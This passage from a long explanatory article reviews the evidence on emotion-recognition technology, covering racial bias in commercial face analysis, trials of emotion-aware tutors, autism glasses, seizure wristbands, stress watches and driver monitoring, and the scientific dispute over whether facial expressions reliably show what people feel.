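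Face++ gave two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, almost equal smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Collison 39% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 60% happy and 0.1% angry. A crowd scanner set to flag anyone above 20% for anger would have flagged Collison but not Hayward.

The test cannot show how often either service was wrong, because there was no independent record of what the players felt or how their faces moved. Some players may have lowered their brows while smiling. A ratio of average scores can also be large even when the scores are small. Microsoft's service, for example, gave Collison a low contempt score but still rated him more than 90% happy. The results also come from male athletes in one league and from software that is now eight years old.

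Real differences in expression are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Both services analysed the same portraits, but one found extra anger and the other extra contempt, which suggests that the software caused at least part of it. Smith Brain Trust (2022) quotes Rhue as saying that a black sales assistant might need "huge smiles" to seem as pleasant as a white colleague. Rhue was describing research on how people judge one another, and software with the same bias would reinforce it.

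*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) points out that Rhue's sample was small and had only two racial categories. To improve on that study, it uses FairFace, a large collection of faces labelled for several races, to test two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB.

The accuracy tests provide little evidence about bias by race, age or sex. The people in WSEFEP are all white and Polish, and those in ADFES were all born in the Netherlands, though some have Turkish or Moroccan heritage. Most of the people in the eight-product test were white, and none was over 45. Küntzler and colleagues did not compare groups either, but they warned that bias was likely because most training collections come from North America and Europe. They also cited research showing that face analysis software identifies the sex of darker-skinned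 people less accurately.

### Measuring movement instead of emotion

Some users now avoid the emotion labels. *Beyond Words*, a 2026 study of mothers talking about their children, used Affdex only to measure facial movements, and cited earlier evidence that its readings agreed with electrical recordings from facial muscles. A Canon subsidiary applied the idea more simply in 2020, fitting its Beijing office with doors that opened for a smile, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The doors only had to detect a smile, so an employee in a bad mood could still get in by faking one.

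Claims about facial movement are easier to defend than claims about emotion because anyone can check them against the video, but each product still needs testing. When Namba and colleagues tested FaceReader on action units, the coded movements of facial muscles, it did only slightly better than chance on posed faces. Glasses, hands and hair can also hide the muscles a program tracks.

Resting faces also differ, so a program may label someone with naturally low brows as angry if it has no picture of that person's relaxed face. Software can correct for this by comparing each face with a neutral picture of the same person, much as Picard wanted computers to learn their owners' habits. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) treats this correction as one of the choices that can change a study's findings. The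 correction is practical in a laboratory, where a participant can sit still for a neutral picture before the experiment. Software scanning a crowd has no neutral picture of each passer-by and would have to use a substitute, as Sebe did for the *Mona Lisa*.

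## Trials of the promised uses in teaching, autism and health

Accuracy tests like those of commercial software cannot show whether a product helps anyone. A tutoring program may correctly detect that a pupil is bored and then respond in a way that annoys them, while glasses that mislabel half the faces might still help a child who looks at faces more often because of them. To find out whether a product helps, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, and compare the results. The most informative comparison group uses the same product with its emotion detection switched off or responding at random, because any other difference between the groups could explain the benefit.

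Picard's 1995 list of uses included teaching, feedback on one's own expression, health monitoring and cars. Researchers have since tried all four, but the kinds of evidence they have produced differ widely.

### A tutor that sympathises

Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis developed AutoTutor, which teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. It asks a question that needs several sentences to answer, compares the student's reply with an ideal answer, and gives hints until the student has covered the main points. It had taught college students well in more than a dozen experiments before Sidney D'Mello and Graesser made a version that responded to emotion.

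The researchers first studied which emotions students have while using the teaching software. Averaged over five studies, students were engaged 24% of the time, bored 18%, confused 17% and frustrated 13%. Surprise, one of the six basic emotions, accounted for 3%. Other research found that most of the six were rare in lessons, so a program that recognised only those would have had little to detect.

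The new version looked for boredom, confusion and frustration in the conversation and in the student's posture and face. It was right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it detected one of the three, its animated tutor changed its expression and tone of voice and offered sympathy, always blaming the material or itself rather than the student. It might tell a bored student that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes". The tutor then gave the same hint or question as the ordinary version would have.

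In the main experiment, 84 people took a test, had two 30-minute lessons on different computer topics with one of the two versions, and took another test. The researchers measured learning as a share of what each student still had to learn:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A student who went from 40% to 70%, for example, had a gain of 0.5.

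Students who knew little at the start learned more from the emotional version, but only in the second lesson, where the advantage was 0.71 standard deviations. They also did better on related topics that the tutor had not covered. Students who knew more never benefited, and *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of such tutors by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, reports that the emotional version was less effective for them in the first lesson. Education Week (2009) quoted Graesser's advice that "you don't want a tutor to get emotional too quick".

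The evidence is encouraging but fragile. Dividing the students by prior knowledge left only about 21 in each group, so the true advantage could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 1.3 standard deviations. There were also four comparisons (two kinds of student in two lessons), which made it more likely that one would look striking by chance. No group received the same sympathetic remarks at random moments, so the experiment could not separate the effect of detecting emotion from the effect of having a kinder tutor.

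A physics tutor called UNC-ITSpoke listened for uncertainty in students' voices and words, and gave extra explanation when a student answered correctly but sounded unsure. In a trial with 72 students, some received the explanations when the program detected uncertainty, some at random and some not at all. The first group learned slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. D'Mello and colleagues blamed this in large part on detection errors, which left the tutor with fewer chances to respond.

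Their review also covers GazeTutor, which used an eye tracker to detect when students looked away, told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. Its 48 students did better on deep-reasoning questions, though they reported no more motivation or engagement. Here students with high academic aptitude gained most, while those with low aptitude learned somewhat less than with the ordinary version. Together, the AutoTutor and GazeTutor results suggest that a response that helps one kind of student can hold back another, even if the detection is perfect.

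### A year in real classrooms

The largest recent trial tested MathSpring, an online program that gives pupils maths problems at their own level. According to WestEd's *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System*, the program infers frustration, anxiety and boredom from how pupils work through the problems, not from their faces. Animated "learning companions" then offer encouragement.

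WestEd, a research organisation, recruited 80 teachers of 10- to 12-year-olds in Massachusetts, of whom 64 took part. It randomly assigned teachers within each school to use MathSpring for a year or to teach as usual. The Institute of Education Sciences, the US government body that paid for the trial, published the main results in 2025. Pupils in the two groups did not differ significantly on the state maths test, on a second maths test, or in their feelings about maths. The researchers also found no particular benefit for weaker pupils, the group in which AutoTutor's gains had appeared.

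Pupils used MathSpring for an average of 190 minutes, or about five minutes a week over a school year. Classes that used it heavily did better than the control group on the state test. But teachers decided how much to use the program, and those who used it most may have had other advantages, such as calmer classes or more computers. The trial also compared the whole product with ordinary teaching, so it cannot show what the emotional support contributed. It does show what a school could expect on average from buying the program, which cost an extra $48 per pupil.

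Tutors built on large language models have revived the idea. *MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that infers a student's emotion from typed messages and webcam images, then prompts the language model to either motivate or challenge the student. Thirty people aged 15 to 55 each solved one problem with this feature on and one with it off, without knowing the order. They generally rated the tutor higher with the feature on. They also took a maths test before and after the sessions, but the reported benefits are in satisfaction and facial expression, not test scores. Positive expressions lasted 1.14 seconds on average with the feature on and 0.93 seconds with it off. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) and was one of three the researchers tested.

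The tutor's readings matched the participants' own corrected labels 60% of the time. Its designers had set it to favor any sign of emotion over neutrality, so it detected 98% of negative moments but only 15% of neutral ones and, in effect, often tried to cheer up people who were fine.

Kar and colleagues also report a "massive" improvement of 23 percentage points in how often an automatic scoring program rated the tutor's replies above reference replies. These ratings came from a program rather than from students, and the improvement depended on the wording of the tutor's instructions. With more detailed instructions, the same language model's replies were rated higher 46% of the time, with or without the emotion feature.

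Sympathy alone may do little to improve students' understanding immediately. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how confused students responded to replies from a language-model tutor. Replies that acknowledged difficulty or offered encouragement were not detectably followed by more understanding or less confusion in the student's next message. The comparison was not randomised, and encouragement could still affect whether students persist over weeks.

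### Glasses that name expressions

Superpower Glass, developed at Stanford University, runs on Google's smart glasses. According to its developers' IEEE Spectrum article, *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions*, a camera in the glasses films the child's family, and software finds their faces and interprets their expressions. Parents can later review selected videos with the child.

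Catalin Voss and colleagues tested the glasses on 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, all of whom were receiving applied behaviour analysis, a standard therapy (HealthDay, 2019). They randomly assigned 40 to use the glasses as well and 31 to continue with therapy alone. They asked families to hold a 20-minute session at home four times a week for six weeks, a total of eight hours.

Children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on one of the trial's four main measures, the socialisation part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales (p = 0.005). This is about a third of a standard deviation, which is 15 points on the Vineland. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly three points either way. Because they were testing four measures, the researchers had set a significance threshold of 0.0125, a quarter of the usual 0.05. The results on the other three measures also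 favoured the glasses but did not meet that threshold.

The Vineland relies on parents' reports of their child's everyday behaviour, and these parents knew whether their child had the glasses. They had run the sessions themselves and may have hoped to see results. The control group had neither an extra activity to match those eight hours of parental attention nor glasses that named expressions at random. The trial therefore supports the combination of glasses, games and family time, but it does not show that naming emotions was the useful part. Of the 71 children, 63 were boys, so the trial provides little evidence about girls.

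*Smart Glasses May Help Children With Autism Recognize Emotions*, in Psychiatric News, lists the US National Institutes of Health and several foundations among the funders. Google supplied the glasses, which it stopped selling in 2023. The senior author, Dennis Wall, had founded a company that sells digital tools for diagnosis and treatment.

### What autistic people wanted instead

Many autistic people object to the goal as well as to the evidence. Autism Answers Back, an advocacy blog, criticised a review of 25 studies of technology for autism for counting only the matching of faces to non-autistic norms as "emotion recognition". The blog adds that autistic participants were not asked in any of the studies what emotional safety meant to them. Training that teaches a child that a scowl means anger makes the child worse at understanding an autistic friend who scowls when concentrating.

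*Love Joy + Autism Robots*, a critique of research on robots for autistic people, bases a related objection on the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic people usually understand one another well, as do non-autistic people, and that most misunderstandings arise between the two groups. If so, training only the autistic child treats a shared difficulty as the child's fault. Such training could still teach the child something useful about non-autistic faces, but a fair trial would also test whether the family had learned to understand the child.

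Microsoft researchers ran into some of these problems when they designed a video-calling program for autistic adults. *Lessons Learned in Designing AI for Autistic Adults* (Begel, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes the program's "Expressiveness Mirror", which showed users how a non-autistic person might interpret their facial expressions. Six emojis stood for Ekman's six emotions, and a bar showed how expressive the user had been over the past minute.

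In a first study, five autistic adults watched recorded conversations with emotion labels added by a human designer. They loved the idea, and one said, "1000% I want this." The researchers then built a working version with automatic recognition and planned to test it with 21 people. After seven sessions, most of the feedback was so negative that they cancelled the second week. One participant complained that "happy" lit up all the time, and others saw "happy" and "sad" light up together. The human designer had never made such mistakes, so the first study had tested reactions to a more accurate recogniser than the one the researchers later built.

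Better accuracy would not have fixed all of the program's problems. Participants could mostly interpret the six basic emotions already, and wanted help with stress, anxiety, confusion, frustration and sarcasm. Many also took the emojis as a reading of their true feelings, and either argued with the program or began to doubt that they understood their own emotions. Participants still liked the idea of a tool that would interpret the other person's face. Begel and colleagues were cautious about this enthusiasm because it was based only on a verbal description of the tool, much as the first group's enthusiasm had been based on labels supplied by a human.

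Tools for managing one's own emotions have been better received. The Conversation's *Wearable technology can change autistic people's lives* reports on focus groups with 34 autistic people and their relatives, carers and teachers. Participants were keen on devices such as watches that detect bodily signs of stress and prompt the wearer to start a coping technique, but said that existing ones cost too much, were hard to use without training and did not suit their needs.

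Picard describes Jodie, a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that measured skin conductance while she waited to give a delayed talk. She paced to calm herself until a friend told her to stop. The recording later showed that her skin conductance had fallen while she paced, and the friend promised not to interfere again. Picard concludes that objective information about emotions "carries much more power" than people's own reports. However, one evening's recording cannot establish that pacing caused the fall. Jodie had already told her friend that pacing helped, but he was persuaded only by the recording, and he might have kept stopping her if it had shown a rise.

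### Seizures and stress on the wrist

Picard began working on epilepsy because of a similar wristband. A student in her laboratory borrowed some to find out what was stressing his autistic brother, who could not speak, and one recorded an enormous rise in skin conductance shortly before the boy had a seizure. Picard later co-founded Empatica, whose Embrace wristband uses skin conductance and a motion sensor to detect convulsive seizures and alert a carer. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it for sale in 2018.

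Doctors can check this kind of output against recordings of the patient. In *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, Onorati and colleagues (2021) gave the wristband to 152 hospital patients who were being recorded continuously on video and by electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity. Three neurologists independently identified the convulsive seizures from these recordings. There were 66 in 429 days, and the wristband detected 92% of those in children and young people and 94% of those in adults.

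It also gave 1.26 false alarms a day in the younger group and 0.57 in adults. For an adult who has one convulsion a month, the adult rate would mean about 17 false alarms for each real one, though the rate at home may differ from that in hospital. Some of the researchers, including Picard, had ties to Empatica. The study measured detection, not whether alarms prevented injuries or deaths, which depends on someone being near enough to respond and still willing to after many false alarms. The wristband successfully uses affective computing's sensors, but to detect convulsions rather than emotion.

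Consumer watches use similar sensors to calculate a stress score. Garmin's runs from 0 to 100 and depends mainly on heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (Siepe and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with how stressed students said they felt. Nearly 800 students in the Netherlands wore Garmin watches for three months and answered short questionnaires on their phones four times a day.

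For most of the students, the watch's stress score had little or no relation to their own reports. Its sleep measurements agreed more closely with what students said about the night before. Sleep is easier to detect than stress because a sleeping person lies still for hours, and easier to report because people know roughly when they went to bed.

Despite this result, the watches may have measured heartbeats accurately, because feelings and bodily signals often diverge. But people who buy a watch to learn when they are stressed probably understand "stress" in its ordinary sense, and in that sense most of these students could learn almost nothing from the score. When a watch and its wearer disagreed, no neurologist could use a video recording to settle which was right.

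### Sleepy drivers and angry drivers

Car makers' driver monitoring depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a system can tell when a driver is becoming drowsy. A common measure is PERCLOS, the share of time, measured over a minute or so, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. In a 1998 study for the US Department of Transportation, David Dinges and colleagues kept volunteers awake for 42 hours and repeatedly asked them to press a button as soon as a signal appeared. Of the drowsiness measures they compared, PERCLOS best tracked how often the volunteers failed to respond.

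Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied commercial trucks fitted with cameras that monitored drivers for signs of fatigue. Compared with driving without warnings, fatigue events fell by 66% when the system warned drivers in the cab and by 95% when it also notified their company. The larger drop suggests that a manager's phone call matters as well as an alarm. But the study counted fatigue events detected by the monitoring system, not crashes, and one of the researchers worked for the company that made the system.

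Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include a drowsiness warning, although many detect drowsiness from steering movements instead of with a camera. The approval tests mainly compare the warnings with drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. The evidence here too relies partly on self-report, but it can also be checked against closed eyes, missed signals and drifting out of a lane.

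In 2018 Affectiva introduced a product for cars that it said could detect joy, anger and surprise as well as drowsiness. Healey and Picard's driving experiment offers only limited support for the claim about emotions, because it could not separate distress from other kinds of arousal. Commercial face software has also often missed anger in tests. Instead of inferring emotions, a developer could predict something that a car can record, such as harsh braking or tailgating.

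### What each output can be checked against

| Use | What the system reports | Independent event to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Boredom, confusion or frustration | None; the student's own report is the closest substitute |
| Autism | The emotion on another person's face | None; that person could say what they felt |
| Health: seizure wristbands | A convulsive seizure | The seizure itself, on video and EEG |
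| Health: consumer watches | A stress score | None |
| Driving: drowsiness | Falling alertness | Missed signals, closed eyes, leaving the lane |
| Driving: emotion | Anger, joy or surprise | None |

When detections can be checked against an independent event, such as a seizure, researchers can count misses and false alarms and so decide whether an alarm is worth having. These counts do not establish a benefit, as the seizure study illustrates. In teaching, by contrast, exams independently measure whether pupils learned more, which makes the MathSpring result informative, but no event confirms that a pupil was frustrated when the program inferred it. The trial therefore could not show whether the program misjudged pupils' feelings, responded to them badly, or judged and responded well without improving learning.

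## The dispute over whether faces show what people feel

In most of the promised uses, no independent event can confirm that a program has inferred the right feeling. Designers rely instead on the general claim that expressions match feelings, so that angry people usually scowl and people who scowl are usually angry. Microsoft treated this claim as settled, although psychologists had been arguing about it for roughly a century. Its website described the emotions its software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", as quoted in a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues.

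### Two theories of emotion

The claim comes from basic emotion theory, whose best-known advocate is Paul Ekman. On this theory, people evolved distinct emotions, each a coordinated response of mind, body and face to a recurring problem. Some of the facial movements may have been useful in themselves. Wide eyes enlarge a frightened person's field of view, for example, and a wrinkled nose may reduce how much contaminated air a disgusted person breathes in. Other people can also take such a face as a warning. Because the responses are inherited, the same faces should accompany the same emotions everywhere.

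The table shows the faces that researchers commonly predict, in the numbered action units of the Facial Action Coding System (FACS).

| Emotion | Action units | What the face does |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7 and 23 | Lowers the brows, raises the upper eyelids, tightens the lids and lips |
| Disgust | 10 | Raises the upper lip |
| Fear | 1, 2 and 5, or 5 and 20 | Raises the upper eyelids, and either raises the brows or stretches the lips |
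| Happiness | 6 and 12 | Raises the cheeks and pulls up the corners of the lips |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 11 and 15, or 1, 4, 15 and 17 | Draws the brows up in the middle and together, pulls down the corners of the lips |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5 and 26 | Raises the brows and upper eyelids, drops the jaw |

Basic emotion theorists regard each of these faces as a prototype around which real expressions vary. People also hide or exaggerate their feelings to suit local customs, which Ekman called display rules. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in this tradition, wrote in 2017 that no set of muscle movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. Newer versions of the theory propose more than 20 emotions and include the face, voice and posture. But the theory still requires each prototype to occur often enough with its emotion, and rarely enough without it, for an observer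 to identify the emotion from it.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the leading advocate of the rival constructionist theory. She holds that "anger" names a varied set of events that people group together for some purpose. She compares an emotion category to a species as Darwin described it, a population of differing individuals in which the average specimen may not exist. A person can be angry at a driver who cuts in, an unfaithful partner or an overcooked piece of fish, and each situation calls for a different action. One angry person may scowl while another smiles or cries, and their heart rate and breathing will depend on what they are doing. Constructionists treat this variation as part of the emotion, whereas basic emotion theorists would attribute much of it to display rules or other outside influences. Constructionists accept that emotions are real,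 but deny that they fall into natural types that an outsider could tell apart by the face or body.

Striking examples do little to settle the dispute, because both theories allow variation. Barrett often uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams with her eyes squeezed shut and her mouth wide open. She looks terrified, but the full picture shows her celebrating after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A basic emotion theorist can accept this example as an exception. To decide between the theories, researchers need to know how often people make the predicted faces, and in which states.

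### What agreement about photographs shows

The traditional evidence for universal expressions comes from asking people to match photographs of posed faces with emotion words. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) cites a large meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Viewers in Western countries gave the expected answer about 85% of the time. In cultures less similar to the United States, such as Japan, Malaysia and Ethiopia, the figure was 72%. Both are far above the 17% expected from guessing among six words.

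Barrett objects that 95% of the pooled studies gave participants a fixed set of answers. A viewer who thought a scowling man was concentrating, or had indigestion, could not say so. When studies let people answer more freely, the answers vary much more, and some people see the same scowl as sadness, hunger or a wish to be left alone. Barrett also argues that the words on a list influence what a viewer sees in the face. Many of the datasets used to train emotion software have the same weakness, because annotators had to choose from a short list.

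Although a fixed list limits the possible answers, it cannot fully explain why viewers in Germany and Ethiopia choose the same one for a scowl. They might do so because the link between expression and emotion is innate, or because they have learned the same stereotypes from films and schoolbooks. Studies of remote communities can help separate these explanations. Barrett counts 11 articles since 2008 that used less restrictive methods in small-scale societies, and says that all of them documented considerable variation in how people interpreted the faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two further experiments of this kind in northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that emotion perception is universal.

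Posed photographs may also be a poor sample of the faces people see. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* describes a study that found infants rarely see such faces. Even if all viewers agreed about a face, that would show only that they interpret it the same way, not what the person in the photograph felt. For a product that claims to detect feelings, the more important evidence comes from experiments that provoke an emotion and record what the face does.

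### The 2019 review

Five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science assessed both kinds of evidence for the journal *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. They examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The group wanted to know whether the evidence was strong enough for the companies, courts and security agencies relying on it. Although Barrett was the lead author, the group said it was not passing judgment on Ekman's theory.

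Barrett and colleagues set four tests that a facial expression must pass before anyone can use it to infer an emotion:

- **Expression rate**, which they call reliability. People who are angry should scowl much more often than chance would predict.
- **Specificity.** People should not regularly scowl in other states, including states such as confusion that may not be emotions at all.
- **Generality.** The pattern should hold in different experiments, in everyday life and in different populations, including infants, people born blind and people in remote societies.
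- **Validity.** Independent evidence should show that the person really is angry.

The researchers counted an expression rate or specificity of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They took these limits from earlier work on how people judge photographs. The limits are useful for comparing studies, but nobody had based them on the accuracy that a court or an employer would need.

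All six emotions passed the weakest version of the first test, since people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But Barrett and colleagues concluded that none of the predicted expressions was consistent and specific enough across people, situations and cultures to diagnose an emotion. They also found that human observers were not consistent enough in judging emotions from faces.

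Hardly any study had tested validity. Researchers usually confirm that a participant is angry by asking, but the review favors a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion. No such measure exists for most emotions, so psychology may be unable to meet this standard. Evidence from everyday life was also scarce. The most sensitive way to record facial movement is to place electrodes over the muscles. The review found 123 articles that had used this method, but none had measured people's natural expressions outside a laboratory.

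Laboratory experiments could understate or overstate how consistently faces express emotion. Experimenters commonly provoke emotion with a photograph or a short film clip, and a basic emotion theorist can argue that these provoke only mild feelings, which produce faint expressions. A constructionist can answer that experimenters choose the most typical triggers for each emotion, such as a snarling dog for fear, and so make expressions look more uniform than they are.

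### What a scowl is worth

Software that labels a scowling face "angry" infers the feeling from the expression. The probability that a scowling person is angry can be very different from the expression rate, which is the probability that an angry person scowls. The difference depends on how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons.

Assume that a person is angry in 10% of moments, scowls in 35% of the angry moments and scowls in 10% of the others. These are invented rates for illustration. Bayes' rule then gives

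$$P(\text{anger} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.35}{0.10 \times 0.35 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.035}{0.125} = 0.28$$

In 1,000 moments, this person would be angry in 100 and scowl in 35 of those. They would also scowl in 90 of the other 900. A program that detected scowls perfectly and labeled each one anger would be wrong 90 times out of 125, or 72% of the time. It would also miss 65 of the 100 angry moments.

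A scowl still raises the probability of anger from 10% to 28%, while its absence lowers that probability to about 7%. A friend who noticed the scowl might sensibly ask what was wrong, but a security guard would have much less reason to detain someone because of it.

Even with higher rates, a scowl can be an unreliable sign of anger. If the person scowled in 90% of angry moments and 10% of the others, the expression would reach the top of the review's "strong" range on both counts. But moments without anger are nine times as common, so the probability of anger given a scowl would still be only 50%.

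### One set of figures, two conclusions

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled experiments on the six basic emotions in three meta-analyses to estimate how often people who feel these emotions show the predicted expressions.

| What they pooled | Average |
|---|---|
| How often the emotion came with the full predicted expression, coded with FACS | .13 |
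| The same, with partial expressions and other coding methods included | .23 |
| Correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and of the predicted expression | .30 |

A proportion of .13 means that the full predicted face appeared in about one in eight episodes. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied considerably between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

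*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a comment in the same journal, reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that the association is 1.5 times as large as a typical effect in social psychology and larger than about three-quarters of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social behaviour.

The comment also disputes which studies belonged in the main analysis. Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out experiments that compared the same person at different times. This matters because some people have much livelier faces than others. A reserved person may barely smile when delighted, while an expressive one grins at a mild joke, and comparing the two hides any link between feeling and face. Comparing each person with themselves removes the problem. The other disputed studies measured amusement, which Durán and Fernández-Dols had not counted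 as happiness. Including them would probably strengthen the link, since people often smile and laugh when amused. But whether amusement is a kind of happiness depends partly on what emotion categories are, so the data alone cannot settle it.

Both conclusions are defensible because "reliably" can mean two things. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected, and psychologists often build theories on weaker ones, but it is far too weak for judging one person. Suppose that one film makes its viewers happier than another does by one standard deviation, that their smiles are stronger by 0.3 standard deviations, and that smiles follow a normal distribution. If a researcher picks one viewer of each film, the viewer of the happier film will have the stronger smile only about 58% of the time. If the researcher compares the average smiles of 100 viewers of each film,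 the average for the happier film will be stronger about 98% of the time. An advertiser comparing audiences could therefore have a good reason to use software that an employer judging individuals should reject.

The low figure of .13 does not settle the dispute either. If people made a certain face in 13% of angry moments and in only 0.1% of others, they would be angry about 94% of the times they made it, given the earlier assumption that people are angry in 10% of moments. The software would miss most anger but would usually be right when it reported anger. A defender of face reading therefore needs evidence of high specificity, meaning that people rarely make the face when they are not angry, more than evidence of a high expression rate. Averages of how often emotions produce their predicted faces do not provide that evidence.

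### Millions of videos

Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues looked for evidence outside the laboratory. Their 2021 study in *Nature* used neural networks to analyse 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries. The networks rated each video for 16 kinds of facial expression and identified what was happening, such as a wedding or a sports event. Each expression was more common in some situations than in others, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. Basic emotion theorists and others who believe in universal expressions saw this as strong support, on a scale that no laboratory could match.

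The main objection is that the network learned to rate faces from human raters, so its label for a new face was a prediction of what those raters would have called it. If they shared a stereotype of how triumph looks, the network would have applied it to all 6 million videos. Using the same network everywhere also removes any disagreement between observers in different countries, which a test of whether people everywhere understand faces alike needs to measure. The study also did not record what anyone in the videos felt, and a guest at a wedding may be bored, jealous or worried.

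Part of the result holds despite this objection. Biased labels cannot easily explain why similar faces turn up at similar events in distant countries. Whatever the raters' labels meant, the network had detected some visible pattern that was more common in the same kinds of situation. The study is therefore better evidence about how people behave at particular events than about what they feel. It also does not show how often people make a given expression at those events, because a face can be more common at weddings than elsewhere and still be rare at weddings.

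*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) addresses the lack of evidence about feelings by pairing 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to film clips with their own reports of what they felt. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between emotional experiences. To find out which movements each dimension involved, they trained another network to measure 31 action units and five other actions, such as putting a hand over the face.

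Self-reports are a clear improvement on observers' labels, and 12 dimensions are more than a list of six emotions would suggest. But a study with so many videos can detect even a weak connection between face and feeling, so a buyer cannot infer from the number of dimensions how often the software would be right about one person.

### Actors with a story to work from

Another way to test the predicted faces is to ask experts in showing emotion. Earlier researchers had typically given ordinary people a one-line prompt, for example that a cousin had just died and they felt very sad. Barrett told Northeastern Global News in 2021 that such prompts lead people to rely on stereotypes.

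*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 portraits from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a detailed scene to play. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The researchers, who included Barrett, asked 839 people to read some of the scenes without seeing the faces and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. They then labeled each scene with its highest-rated emotion. Anger was the most common label, with 128 scenes, and awe had two.

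Three trained coders recorded the action units in each portrait. The researchers could not use software for this because the coders found that it consistently got some action units wrong. They then calculated how closely each face matched the one predicted for its emotion:

$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{number of action units in both faces}}{\text{total number of action units in the two faces}}$$

The score is 1 for identical faces and 0 for faces with nothing in common. If an actor in an angry scene used units 4, 5, 23 and 25, three of them would be among the predicted units, 4, 5, 7 and 23. The score would be 6/8, or 0.75.

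Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderate expression rates and specificity. The researchers also let an algorithm group the scenes by their emotion ratings, without using the 13 labels, and chose the grouping in which the faces within each group were most alike, which had 80 groups. In 34 of them the typical match between faces was at least 0.4, but only one of these had faces resembling the predicted expression for a single basic emotion, fear. In another group, most actors raised their cheeks, tightened their eyelids and smiled. Their scenes evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

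These groups are weak evidence for any alternative set of emotions. Ten of the 12 most consistent groups contained only two to four portraits, and so few faces can easily look alike by chance. Many scenes probably evoked several emotions at once, which would make the actors' faces less likely to match any one predicted expression. Actors may also avoid the obvious expression because it looks like bad acting, and a photograph captures only an instant of a performance. The study therefore cannot show how often angry people scowl.

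Portraits of professional actors cast doubt on the posed collections of faces on which engineers trained early emotion software. The faces in those collections are highly uniform, and the portraits suggest that much of the uniformity came from the instructions. When actors were given a story instead of an emotion word, they produced varied faces. Separate groups of viewers then rated the portraits with and without the stories, and their judgments of the emotion changed with the context.

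### Heartbeats and brain scans

Some engineers have hoped to avoid the problem of misleading faces by measuring the body, but the same dispute extends to bodily responses. The strong form of basic emotion theory predicts that each emotion has a bodily "fingerprint", a distinctive pattern in heart rate, breathing, sweating and other involuntary responses. Constructionists expect the pattern to depend on what the person is about to do.

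*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of adults. Many bodily measures changed clearly during emotions, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied a good deal between studies. Differences in method, such as whether researchers used films or mental images to provoke the emotion, explained little of this variation.

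Defenders of fingerprints reply, in an argument developed by the psychologist Robert Levenson, that laboratory methods may be too mild and that distinctive patterns may emerge only in strong, real emotions. Siegel, Barrett and their colleagues object that such explanations make the theory hard to disprove. Their own theory has a similar weakness. It predicts that responses will vary in ways that make sense in context, but the meta-analysis could show only that they vary. To test the rest of the prediction, researchers would have to say in advance which situation will produce which response.

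The result is compatible with the success of the program that learned to recognise Jennifer Healey's intended emotions from her bodily signals, because one person's responses can follow a pattern that other people do not share. A wristband trained on its owner's responses would therefore have no basis for identifying a stranger's emotions.

Brain scans have led to the same argument. In 2020 Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues published scans of five people who had each watched more than 2,000 short film clips, and reported that activity in each brain corresponded to 34 emotion categories. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, argue that the original analysis had favoured this result in several ways:

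1. The emotion ratings came from other people, between 9 and 17 for each clip. The researchers averaged their answers, which hid differences between individuals.
2. Before grouping the scans, the researchers kept only those parts of the brain whose activity the emotion ratings predicted best.
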